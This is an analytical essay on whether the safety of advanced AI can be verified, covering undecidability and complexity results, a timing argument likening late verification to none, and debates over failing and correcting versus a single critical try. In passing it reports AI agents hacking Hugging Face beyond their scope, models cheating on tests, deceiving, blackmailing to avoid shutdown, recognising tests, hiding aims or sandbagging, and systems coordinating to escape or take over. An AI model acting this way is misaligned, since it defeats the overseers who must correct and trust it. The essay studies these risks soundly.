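# When a temporary gap in verifying AI safety works like a permanent one

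## Background: what it takes to show that an AI system is safe, and what can stand in the way

Verifying an AI system means producing evidence strong enough to support a stated claim about its safety. The evidence can be a mathematical proof, test results, an inspection of the system's internals, or a mix of these. Engineers do comparable work on bridges, aircraft and reactors before anyone depends on them. Researchers disagree about whether it can be done for AI, mainly because of superintelligence, which is AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some hold that nobody will ever be able to show in advance that such a system is safe, while others say only that nobody can show it today.

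Those are very different claims about mathematics and about the future of a young science. But they may have the same practical implications, because a method for checking that a system is safe can't help people decide whether to build it if the method is developed only after the system is built. Judging whether the implications are the same requires understanding what verification involves and what can hinder it.

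### Checking a system whose behaviour nobody wrote

A programmer writes out the behaviour of payroll software line by line, and a colleague can compare those lines with a specification, a document that states what the program must do. Even when software can be checked this way, full checking is rare. Yampolskiy (2016) observes in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* that most software is released without any attempt at formal verification, and he cites estimates of 2.3 to 50 bugs per thousand lines of code.

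A neural network is made differently. Its developers choose an arrangement of simple arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and a training procedure then changes the weights until the network's outputs score well on a large set of examples. Engineers do not write the resulting behaviour themselves, and they cannot read it off the weights as they would read a line of code. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, recounts how AI agents from the company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident. One agent had produced text that described the exploit as outside the intended scope and noted that its peers were doing it, and had then carried on. No line of source code specifies this behaviour, so reading the source code would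 not have revealed it.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) describes a paradox. Developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules that good behaviour in the real world would require, but to teach a system those rules thoroughly, they would need examples that only someone with the full list could supply. The argument goes too far if applied to every kind of safety, since ruling out a handful of catastrophes takes a much shorter list than ruling out every mistake. But it is right that people checking a trained network lack a full list of rules to check it against.

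It is also unclear what that document should contain, because "safe" has no agreed formal definition. Großmann takes from the philosopher Iason Gabriel a list of five things that people may want an AI system to follow: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can conflict, and they can depend on facts that nobody knows yet. In one of Großmann's examples, a system helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction, which looks harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on nearly the same binding. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) collected more than thirty published definitions of the problem of controlling AI before offering his own. As an easy case, he gives a program that plays noughts and crosses, whose source code one can check completely.

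The formal results below avoid this problem by assumption. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) assume there is a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. They concede that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

### Proof, tests, inspection and the safety case

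A formal proof starts from an exact description of a system and shows that the system can never break its specification. Unlike any set of tests, it covers inputs that nobody has tried. Its weak point is the world outside the system. Yampolskiy, citing work by Sanjit Seshia and Dorsa Sadigh, reports that engineers may not even be able to identify which features of the environment the proof has to model.

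Behavioural testing means running the system and watching what it does. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), safety researchers, unlike ordinary AI researchers, have to provide evidence that hazardous behaviour is absent, even when an adversary tries to elicit it. The 0.1 per cent of cases that failed therefore matter more than a score of 99.9 per cent. Systems may also behave differently under test. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that familiarity with testing can inflate a score.

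Interpretability research tries to work out what the computations inside a network do. It could help verify safety by exposing a system that passes every test for the wrong reasons. Some monitoring tools already use a model's internal representations to detect misbehaviour, but detecting a warning sign falls far short of understanding the whole model.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It draws on the other methods and must show how they fit together by identifying which hazards exist, what controls each one, and why a reader should believe the argument. Yao objects that nobody can list all the hazards of an AI system in an open world, so a safety case for one fails at the first of these tasks. This objection is stronger for a general-purpose system than for one whose use the developer has restricted.

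None of these methods gives certainty. Even a proof may contain an error, or the program that checked it may have a fault. A usable safety claim therefore says that the probability of a particular system causing a serious accident, in a particular use and over a particular period, is below a stated figure. Someone can be highly confident in such a claim without being certain that no accident will ever happen, and much of the dispute about superintelligence depends on which of the two a speaker means.

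### The argument against building, and three meanings of "cannot"

The simplest form of the argument has three premises: a superintelligence that went wrong could do irreversible harm, up to human extinction; nobody should build one unless someone has first shown it to be safe; and nobody can show that. The conclusion is that nobody should build one.

Yampolskiy concludes in his 2020 paper that the control problem has no solution, that the best anyone can hope for is "safer" AI, and that there is no such thing as partial safety where the survival of humanity is at stake. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, calls for a halt to AI development until researchers have solved the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Großmann quotes this call from a 2026 statement by the institute. A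 halt on that condition makes sense only if the problem can be solved, and Großmann, who regards alignment as a task without an end point, attacks the institute's position for assuming that it can be.

"Nobody can show that it is safe" can mean three things:

- No future method could show it, because a theorem or the nature of the problem forbids it. This is an *in-principle limit*.
- A method exists on paper, but carrying it out would take more computation or labour than anyone can supply. This is a *cost limit*.
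- Present knowledge and tools fall short, and better ones might succeed. This is a *contingent limit*.

Writers on the subject have defended all three, often without saying which.

### Limits in principle: what Rice's theorem rules out

Most in-principle arguments draw on a theorem that H. G. Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns what a program does, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs, rather than features of its text such as its length. Rice proved that if some programs have a behavioral property of this kind and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. "Never produces a harmful output" is such a property, provided someone has defined "harmful".

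The proof follows in a few short steps from an older result about the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every program and every input.

1. Suppose that a perfect safety checker existed, one that takes any program and returns "safe" or "unsafe", always correctly and always after a finite time.
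2. Pick any program A and any input w, and ask whether A ever stops when it runs on w.
3. Write a new program B. Whatever input B receives, it first runs A on w and throws the result away. If that run ever ends, B goes on to do something harmful.
4. If A never stops on w, B never gets past its first stage. It produces no output at all and harms nobody. If A does stop, B is unsafe.
5. The checker's verdict on B would therefore settle whether A stops on w. The same trick would work for every A and every w, and Turing showed that no algorithm can do that. So the perfect checker cannot exist.

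(If the definition of safety counts a program that never answers as unsafe, the proof works with the roles swapped, so that B does something harmless in step 3.) Nobody would sell a program like B. The proof still holds, because the supposed checker had to handle every program, but B's artificiality affects what one may conclude from the proof.

Yampolskiy (2016) argues for unverifiability on different grounds. A proof is only as trustworthy as whoever checked it, and the checker may be faulty, so each checker needs another checker, without end. In practice the chain usually stops at a single person whose inner workings nobody can inspect. He concludes that a 100 per cent guarantee is impossible even in theory, and that AI, especially superintelligence, is unverifiable and so potentially unsafe. The regress is hard to dispute, but it isn't specific to AI. Yampolskiy applies it to all mathematics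 and software, and to his own paper, which he describes in the acknowledgements as probably correct. He also holds that probabilistic methods should provide as much assurance as people are willing to pay for. People already rely on that kind of assurance when they accept theorems or board aircraft.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the most sweeping claim in a June preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without restriction. He argues that, for a system that stays fixed, no verifier can always be right, always reach a verdict and always do so in reasonable time. For a system that changes itself, he proves that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a safety property will survive the next change. Given a condition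 on how the changes work, keeping its safety status through the next change is itself a property of what a program does, so Rice's theorem applies directly. He adds that using another AI system as a supervisor does not help, because a supervisor strong enough for the job is as hard to certify as the system it supervises.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument from Turing's result and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The paper concludes that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in ways that nobody can predict in general.

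These results cover all programs at once, perfect certainty, and unrestricted self-modification. A developer deciding whether to release a system usually has a narrower question, and several of those remain open.

No procedure can decide for every program whether it is safe, but a particular program may still have a proof of safety. Melo and colleagues start from a finite set of components and operations with a proven property and show how to combine them into an unlimited family of systems that all have it. In the earlier preprint of that work, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude that developers should build from this family instead of trying to certify whatever training produces. Rice's theorem also permits a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", which a cautious regulator can treat as "no".

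Gumbau Mezquita replies that a guarantee for one finite system does not carry over to all the finite systems it might turn itself into, and that certifying all of them is again impossible. He grants, however, that a single fixed finite system can be checked by exhaustive search. That concession is most of what Melo and colleagues need for a model that its developer freezes before release. His objection still holds for a system that can rewrite itself at will. But free rewriting is a design choice, and he notes that his theorem may not apply if the designer restricts the system to a small fixed set of permitted changes. He also concludes that only systems that have stopped changing can have lasting certificates, which goes further than his theorem supports. Undecidability means that no single procedure can answer every question in an endless family, but any one of those questions may still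 have an answer that can be proved.

Halting results concern programs that may run forever, so they don't rule out checking a claim about a bounded period, such as the next million steps. Melo and colleagues discuss a language model that runs in a loop as an agent. Each answer ends, but the loop may not, so a judge is no longer guaranteed to see a final output. Stopping the system after a set number of steps restores the guarantee but makes the agent less useful.

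That leaves claims with a stated probability of error. Gumbau Mezquita considers verifiers that check a finite number of behaviours and approve a system if all of those are safe. For any such verifier, he constructs a sequence of unsafe systems, each a modification of the one before, that the verifier approves at every stage. Each system behaves well on exactly the inputs the verifier will examine and badly on all others. This works only if the builder knows the tests beforehand and the verifier examines only outputs. It does not cover a verifier that draws its tests at random or inspects the system's internals. Gumbau Mezquita does not claim that such a sequence is likely to arise by accident, and he calls it an empirical question whether a given system ever ends up in the gap.

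The theorems alone are therefore not enough to support the argument against building. They would be enough if safety required certainty, as Yampolskiy demands when he rejects partial safety. But by his own regress argument, no flight-control software in service meets that standard either.

### Limits of cost: finite checks that nobody could finish

A fixed neural network with inputs of fixed size always finishes its computation, so the halting problem does not arise. If the input has L bits, one can in principle run the network on every possible input and ask the judge about each output. Melo and colleagues point out that this makes the question decidable but requires 2<sup>L</sup> runs. A message of forty characters at eight bits each has 320 bits, so there are about 2 × 10<sup>96</sup> possible messages, compared with roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. Gumbau Mezquita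 compares checking every input to chess, a finite game with some 10<sup>44</sup> positions, too many for any machine ever to examine them all.

Yao claims to prove that, in general, no cleverer method than exhaustive search exists. The preprint presents five "pillars of impossibility". The computational pillar, which bears most directly on verification, is that checking whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains yes-or-no questions for which one counterexample is enough to establish a "no". It is easy to show that a system is unsafe once someone has found an input that makes it behave unsafely, but showing that no such input exists can take impossibly long.

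Yao's proof starts from a standard hard problem in coNP, which is to decide whether a logical formula with m variables is a tautology, meaning that it is true under every assignment of "true" and "false" to those variables. Yao describes a system that reads the m values and acts safely exactly when they make the formula true. The system is then perfectly safe if and only if the formula is a tautology. A fast and infallible safety checker could therefore identify tautologies quickly, and one could use it to solve every other problem in coNP quickly too. Most computer scientists expect that no such checker exists, although nobody has proved it.

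The preprint states four assumptions. First, the systems are expressive enough to implement any yes-or-no function of a given finite set of inputs. Second, verification has to give a worst-case guarantee, so a system fails if there is even one conceivable bad input. Third, risk never falls as the error rate rises. Fourth, society's tolerance for error shrinks towards zero as AI becomes more capable. The complexity result depends on the first two assumptions, and the other two are meant to show that the result matters.

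How much the result matters depends on the error rate that people will accept. The proof in the appendix supports Yao's claim that the result survives a small error rate only if that rate is below 2<sup>−m</sup>, where 2<sup>m</sup> is the number of possible inputs. A rate that low allows no bad inputs at all. Yao expects society to want a standard of one failure in a billion, and places this well inside the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. The proof does cover that standard at m = 20, but then there are only about a million inputs and a laptop can try them all. From m = 30 upward, the threshold is below one in a billion, so the proof no longer applies to that standard.

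Above that threshold, sampling becomes an option. If a tester draws three billion inputs at random from the conditions of real use and sees no failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion, however many possible inputs the system has. At a thousand decisions a second, the speed in one of Yao's illustrations, the test takes about five weeks.

Yao has a serious reply about "the conditions of real use", which tests may fail to reproduce. A capable system is an optimiser that seeks out edge cases, so we may learn little from its average performance. It may behave well during testing but not afterwards, or change its surroundings until the old sample no longer represents them. If so, we should plan for the worst case. But these are conjectures about how advanced AI will behave. Experiments could investigate them, and the theorem neither depends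 on them nor supports them.

Großmann lists several other complexity results that point in a similar direction. In one, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove that checking even simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer, the architecture behind current language models, belongs to a class of problems whose memory needs can grow exponentially with their size. Großmann cautions that these are worst-case results, which do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to check. Yao's preprint would have benefited from the same caution. Earlier work by Katz and colleagues supports Großmann's point. They proved in 2017 that verifying simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which is also a worst-case result, but they also built Reluplex, an algorithm for checking such networks that Yao describes as promising for specific, bounded problems.

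### Limits of present tools: proofs too long to read

A check that is impossible at one time can become routine later, as has happened in mathematics. For most of the field's history, mathematicians could check a proof by reading it. Then computers began to produce proofs so large that, as Yampolskiy notes, they seemed beyond human verifiers. By 2016 the largest was 200 terabytes, for a problem about Pythagorean triples, the whole-number side lengths of right-angled triangles. No one will ever read that proof, and in 1950 nobody could have checked a proof of that size. But programs called proof checkers, which compare every inference with a fixed list of permitted rules, now routinely check proofs far too long for a person to read.

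The comparison makes AI verification look somewhat easier than it is. Logicians had agreed on what counts as a correct inference long before the machines arrived, so toolmakers knew their goal. There is no such agreement on what counts as "safe". If a contingent limit is holding up the verification of advanced AI, better tools are probably only part of what would remove it.

### Why people seldom know which limit they face

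A team that has tried for years to verify some class of systems, and failed, can't tell from its failures alone which of the three limits it has hit. Its record would be the same whether a theorem rules verification out, the computing is too expensive, or nobody has had the necessary idea yet. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, distinguishes between using "impossible" to mean a mathematical proof from stated axioms and using it to mean "I can't see any way to do that". He admits that all his own uses had been of the second kind. Yampolskiy expresses the same uncertainty in his 2016 paper, where he writes that the mind of a human checker is not verifiable with current technology and possibly not in principle.

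A theorem about an AI system applies to a mathematical model of that system, and the choice of model can decide the answer. According to Großmann, Agarwal (2026) shows that checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, which compute each output in a fixed number of steps, and undecidable for architectures that can carry out any computation. A language model that gives one answer resembles a feed-forward network. The same language model running in a loop with tools and a large memory comes closer to an architecture that can carry out any computation. Whether an analyst finds a limit on computing resources or a limit in principle therefore depends on whether they analyze the network alone or the whole agent.

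The wording of a safety claim also affects what stands in the way of verifying it. "This system will never harm anyone" can run into Rice's theorem, which rules out a general algorithm for deciding such claims about all programs. "No input of this length triggers a forbidden action" covers a finite number of inputs, but checking them may take too much computation. "This system will not copy itself to another server in the next month" may need only a better monitoring tool. Even the difficulty of checking the long proofs can be described in more than one way, since enough clerks could have checked many of them by hand, and what looked like a limit on resources depended on the tools available at the time.

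The burden of proof favours neither side. Yudkowsky points out that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, and that one counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has shown the problem to be solvable either, even in principle, and that computer scientists normally show that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it. Each is right that the other has no proof. In the same passage as his objection, Yudkowsky guessed that the problem is probably solvable but that no one will get around to solving it in time.

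## The argument that a late answer is as good as none

Yudkowsky's guess that a solution will come too late and Yampolskiy's conclusion that there is none can lead to the same advice, which is not to build a superintelligence. From Yampolskiy's view the step is short. From Yudkowsky's milder view it takes an argument with four premises:

1. By some deadline, somebody will decide whether to build or deploy a system of a given capability.
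2. Adequate verification of that system will not exist by the deadline.
3. If the decision to go ahead turns out to be wrong, nobody can undo it.
4. Nobody should take a decision of that kind without adequate verification.

It follows that at the deadline the right choice is not to go ahead, exactly as it would be if verification were impossible.

### How the premises work together

Premises 1 and 2 imply that nobody can choose a verified system on the day of the decision, so the choice is between an unverified system and none. Letting work continue until the system is running counts as choosing the unverified system. Premises 3 and 4 then rule out that choice. None of these steps depends on why verification is missing.

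Premise 2 is also weaker than any theorem that AI safety cannot be verified. Anyone who thinks verification is impossible in principle must accept that it will not exist by next March, but a person can accept that without thinking it is impossible. Objections to arguments from Rice's theorem therefore don't affect this argument, because they show only that verification may be possible some day.

Premise 3 makes a late verdict equivalent to none. If people could undo a wrong decision, a verdict that arrived eight years after release would still be worth having, because the developer could withdraw a system that failed and end the risk. But if the harm is permanent, the verdict arrives too late to prevent it.

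The conclusion applies only to one choice on one date. What people should do before that choice, or after refraining, may still depend on whether verification will ever become possible.

*The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), comes close to stating all four premises. MIRI's staff would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They expect that AI without today's defects is possible in principle, but they regard it as a long-term hope and could easily see the work taking several generations of researchers. Some mistakes would cause extinction, leaving nobody to learn from them. They therefore want no one to build a superintelligence, at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can do so and survive. MIRI writes mostly about alignment, not verification,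 but requiring a consensus means requiring evidence. One of the best-known calls for a halt thus relies on a contingent limit and a short deadline, not on an impossibility theorem.

The premises depend on different kinds of evidence. Premise 1 depends on how fast capabilities are growing, what developers plan, and whether governments or companies could move the deadline. Premise 2 depends on the pace of alignment science, how much of that research has to happen in sequence, and whether AI systems can do some of it. Premise 4 is partly a value judgement. It is relevant what risks people accept from other dangerous technologies and what they would lose by waiting, but no measurement will settle how much risk is acceptable.

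### What "practically permanent" means

The verification frontier is the highest capability level at which verification to the required standard is possible at a given time. Write V(t) for the frontier at time t. Now take a decision about a system of capability c, with a deadline D. The verification gap is *practically permanent* for that decision if both of these are true:

- V(D) < c, so nobody can verify the system by the deadline.
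- V(t) ≥ c is possible for some later t, so neither a theorem nor an unpayable cost rules verification out for good.

Whether a gap is practically permanent depends on the decision being made. The same gap can be practically permanent for a company that has to choose this spring and only a delay for a government that will choose in ten years. This also depends on the standard of evidence, since V is lower when a safety case has to show that a risk is no more than one in a billion than when one in a thousand is enough.

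### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers and a single scale for capabilities, though real capabilities do not fit on one. Suppose the verification frontier is at 0 today and rises by 5 units a year. The most capable system is at 20, and developers add 15 units a year. At the critical level, 50, a system could do irreversible harm.

| Year | Most capable system | Verification frontier | Gap |
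|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 10 | 170 | 50 | 120 |

Researchers can verify today's system in year 4, when the verification frontier reaches 20. By then developers have a system at 80. Developers build the critical system, at 50, in year 2 (20 + 15 × 2 = 50), but researchers can't verify it until the frontier reaches 50 in year 10, eight years later.

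More generally, a system that developers build in year b has a capability of 20 + 15b. The frontier reaches that level in year (20 + 15b) ÷ 5, which is 4 + 3b. The wait is therefore 4 + 2b years, so each further year of progress adds two years. But the wait is always finite, so researchers will eventually verify every system.

By year 10, researchers would have verified every system from the first two years, including the critical one, and anyone who had called one of those systems unverifiable would have been wrong. But researchers could not verify the newest system, at 170, until year 34, when the newest would be at 530.

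Two statements about this world sound alike:

- For every system, there is a year by which researchers can verify it.
- There is a year by which researchers can verify every system built so far.

In the example, the first statement is true and the second is false, though they differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is". Everyone has a mother, but it does not follow that someone is everyone's mother. In the same way, "researchers will crack each of these systems in the end" does not imply that they will ever have cracked all the systems in existence. The decision in year 2 depends on whether the frontier has reached 50 by then, not on either statement, and the frontier is only at 10.

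This problem can arise even if the gap does not widen. If the frontier also rose by 15 a year, the gap would stay at 20, every system would wait sixteen months to be verified, and the newest would always be unverified. If the frontier rose by 20 a year, it would overtake the most capable system in year 4 and stay ahead. But it would reach 50 only in the middle of year 2, about six months after developers had built the critical system, so the temporary gap would have the same effect as a permanent gap on the one decision that mattered.

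A straight line probably implies that we know more than we do about how verification advances. A single discovery could raise the frontier from 10 to 60 in a month, much as proof checkers suddenly made whole classes of enormous proofs checkable. If that happened before the deadline, premise 2 would be false.

### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have been working on a similar timing problem for more than a decade. A large quantum computer would break the public-key cryptography that people now use to protect data on the internet. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, warned that organisations need to move to new methods before anyone builds such a computer, and sooner still if they promise long-term confidentiality. The rule known as Mosca's inequality compares three lengths of time:

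- x, the shelf life of a secret, or how many years it has to stay secret;
- y, the number of years the migration to new methods will take;
- z, the number of years until a code-breaking quantum computer exists.

If x + y > z, some secrets will come out while they still matter. People go on encrypting with the old method until year y, and whatever they encrypt just before the switch has to stay secret until year x + y. But from year z, someone can read it. An adversary can copy encrypted traffic now, store it, and decrypt it once the computer exists.

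The teaching site *Store Now Decrypt Later* uses the example of medical records that must stay private for 30 years (x), at a hospital that takes 5 years to replace its encryption (y), when the old method can be broken in 15 years (z). The last records encrypted with the old method should stay private until year 35, but they become readable in year 15, twenty years early. The hospital was behind for only five years and everything it encrypts afterwards is safe, but no later upgrade can make the old records secret again.

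The deadline can also move. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, wrote in 2026 that he had spent months drafting an article arguing for taking time over one part of the migration, redesigning protocols to fit larger digital signatures. He abandoned that advice because he now thought the work had to be finished by 2029 instead of 2035. For key exchange, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key, he wanted software to start treating the old methods as a potential compromise already, since users can hardly ensure that everything they send will stop being sensitive within three years.

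The AI example is the special case in which x is zero. The inequality then becomes y > z, which easily holds with verification ten years away and the critical system two years away. The AI case is also worse in two ways. First, Mosca could point to viable replacements, so the main question was how quickly people would install them, whereas nobody has a design for an adequate check on a superintelligence. Second, cryptographic losses accumulate gradually, so a hospital that migrates a year earlier saves a year's worth of records. But if a critical system does irreversible harm soon after its release, completing verification seven years late is no better than completing it eight years late.

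### The case for failing and correcting

In most engineering, people build something without fully verifying it, watch it fail and repair it. Several alignment researchers expect AI to go the same way. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes his reason, that alignment is easier than expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He does not expect any new model to bring a decisive strategic advantage (roughly, the ability to take control whatever everyone else does), because new models need a lot of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been very smooth.

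Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, describes such a cycle of failure and repair in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Of several models that developers had trained heavily by reinforcement learning, a method based on trial, error and reward, some cheated on programming tests, others were deceptive, and most would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. In 2025 Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it. Anthropic added training material to counter this behaviour, and the measured rate fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, and stayed there. He expects the transition to AI systems that can do alignment research themselves to be continuous as well, so that developers can adapt their safeguards a step at a time.

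The record is Anthropic's assessment of its own models, and Leike calls his best measure of alignment very imperfect. In that measure, one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Still, the company found a fault, changed the training and saw the fault disappear from its tests, which is an example of learning from failure. This does not establish that the cycle will continue to work for much more capable systems. Leike himself describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. He considers the alignment of superintelligence an unsolved problem, and thinks there may not be much time to solve it.

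### The case for a single critical try

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, divide the development of AI into two periods in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the first period, which they call Before, no AI system is powerful enough to kill everyone. In the second, After, one or several could do it if they preferred to. Every test that people could survive failing takes place Before, and what they learn from it has to hold After.

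They compare this to making a co-worker called Bob dictator of a country. One could first make him mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his position. But Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can throw him out, so his good conduct is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

A developer might instead trick a weaker system into believing it has a chance to seize power, and train it to decline. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on a system that isn't smart enough to see through the trick. It would be better to read the system's internal states and predict from them how it would act, but the prediction would depend on a theory of how minds change as they grow more capable, and nobody could fully test that theory until After.

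A participant in the online discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* objects to the idea that smooth progress helps: "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." In the worked example, adding capability in steps of one unit instead of fifteen would make neighbouring systems more alike, but developers would still cross the critical level when they went from 49 to 50.

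Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives examples from engineering history of projects that included many small tries but only one large one. The engineers of Viking 1, an American probe that landed on Mars, foresaw that they might need to repair it from Earth, so they built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. It accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact, so they could not send a correction. Another example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built after the First World War. The German army crossed the border gradually in 1940, one unit after another, but France did not have time to learn from the first units and build different defences.

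These examples show that a project can be irretrievable even when many of its parts can be retried, but they don't show how probable failure is. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) points out that drinking from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water could contain a deadly poison and the drinker couldn't learn from the mistake. Nobody worries, because the water is almost certainly fine. The Moon landing worked on the first try after people had practised under similar enough conditions. Carlsmith therefore treats "there will be a first critical try" and "people cannot learn enough beforehand" as separate claims.

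Only the claim about a critical try concerns premise 3. Whether people can learn enough beforehand concerns premise 2, because tests on weaker systems that transferred reliably to stronger ones would be a form of verification available before the deadline. Many replies to Yudkowsky and Soares are in effect objections to premise 2. For example, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, grants in the discussion of *A non-review* that conditions before and after the critical point differ, but says they may be similar in the respects that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

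Sam Marks, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, accepts that there will be critical tries. He thinks each capability level carries some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that preparing with weaker systems can lower that probability substantially. He sees the disagreement as being about how much of what people learn from weaker systems carries over. Another commenter compares this to a painter wondering whether sales will cover the rent, a question that isn't answered by saying that selling paintings brings in money. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, an outlet on law and security, also lists what happens before the first superhuman system as one of three questions they have not settled.

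Neither side has given a defensible estimate of how much will carry over from weaker AI systems to stronger ones. Yudkowsky is right that one sufficiently bad failure could be final, but his analogies do not provide that estimate. Garriga-Alonso and Leike have evidence that correction has worked so far, but all of it comes from systems that could not have prevented the correction.

### What makes a failure final

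Whether a developer gets a second try depends less on how a system's intelligence compares with ours than on the circumstances of its deployment.

Carlsmith defines a critical try as one where AI systems could take over if they tried, and he separates cases where one system could do so alone from cases that involve several. Garriga-Alonso's reasons about the balance of power count against a single new model pulling far ahead of everyone else, but they are weaker against a group of systems that coordinate. If companies and armies come to rely on some AI systems to contain others, those systems may together have the power that no single one has. Carlsmith thinks the world can and should try to prevent any single system from reaching that position, but he expects that preventing it for groups will be hard if AI development doesn't slow down. Denying the systems unmonitored ways to communicate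 would help, at least while they are only somewhat better than humans.

Speed matters too, because even systems that never communicate could overwhelm people by seeking power at around the same time. If a second system escapes from a laboratory six months after the first, people may have regained control in between, but they may not if the escapes are only days apart. Copies of one model share whatever fault it has, which makes failures close together more likely. A commenter on *The Problem* argues that several years with AI systems of roughly human ability would leave the world much better placed than a quick jump to vastly superhuman ones. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the research organisation Forethought expects a fast transition. If AI greatly accelerates research, it argues, people will by default have no time for slow trial and error.

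Correction also requires tools that still work after the failure, and Viking 1 shows how easily an error can disable them. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights it has published, because anybody may have a copy. MIRI adds that shutting systems down becomes more costly as the economy comes to depend on them. If the cost becomes too high, being able to shut them down offers little protection.

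Finally, people can correct only the failures they notice. Suppose a system behaves well in a thousand tests. This result is equally likely whether the system has no harmful aims or has them and is skilled at hiding them, so the tests give no reason to favour either explanation. They are strong evidence against the system being a clumsier one that gives itself away in one test out of a hundred, because its chance of getting through all thousand would be 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about one in 23,000.

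Today's models seem closer to the clumsy case. MIRI itself describes the first systems that plot to deceive their evaluators as relatively bad at it. Leike reports that Anthropic removed some training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, and that the finished model was less aware of being tested and less misaligned. If the model had been behaving well mainly because it knew it was being tested, we would expect it to have behaved worse after the change. So the current record of failure and correction is informative, but it will become less so as systems get better at concealment.

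Premise 3 is false for most systems now in use, because they usually fail in ways that people can see and still respond to. METR could investigate the attack on Hugging Face after it happened, and the lessons could go into the next model. But premise 3 is true almost by definition for a system that could, alone or together with others, disable everyone who could correct it.

Carlsmith notes that people will not necessarily know when the first critical try is taking place. A developer who plans to release a system and fix whatever goes wrong is therefore assuming that the system is below the critical level, and that assumption is itself a safety claim that needs verifying. In the worked example, someone who releases a system at 45 and relies on later repairs has to be able to tell it from one at 50. That may be much easier than proving that a system at 50 has good aims, since a weak system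 cannot pass a test that is beyond it, although a strong system can appear weak by failing on purpose.

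## Where the kind of limit still changes the decision

If nobody may take an irreversible decision without verification, a temporary gap and a permanent one lead to the same choice at the deadline. But some people don't treat that rule as absolute and instead weigh the risk against the downsides of waiting. They can make opposite choices depending on whether the gap will eventually close. People who treat the rule as absolute must still decide what to do after they refrain, such as whether to fund more research and how long a ban should last.

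### Option value

In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of waiting before an irreversible act. Suppose a government is considering a dam that would flood a wild valley. If it waits a year, it can still build the dam, but once it floods the valley, it cannot restore it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that a government that expects to learn more about what the valley is worth has an extra reason to wait, even if it doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average outcome. They called the extra value of waiting quasi-option value. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and used the term option value.

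The OECD defines this value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If the government will know no more about the valley in ten years than it does today, waiting would leave it with the same choice and the same evidence, after ten years without the electricity.

The outcome of launching a superintelligence is uncertain and the launch can't be undone, so the value of waiting depends on whether better evidence could arrive in the meantime. It could if the limit on verification is contingent. But if the evidence will never improve, because a theorem rules it out or because improving it would take more resources than anyone could supply, there is no benefit in waiting.

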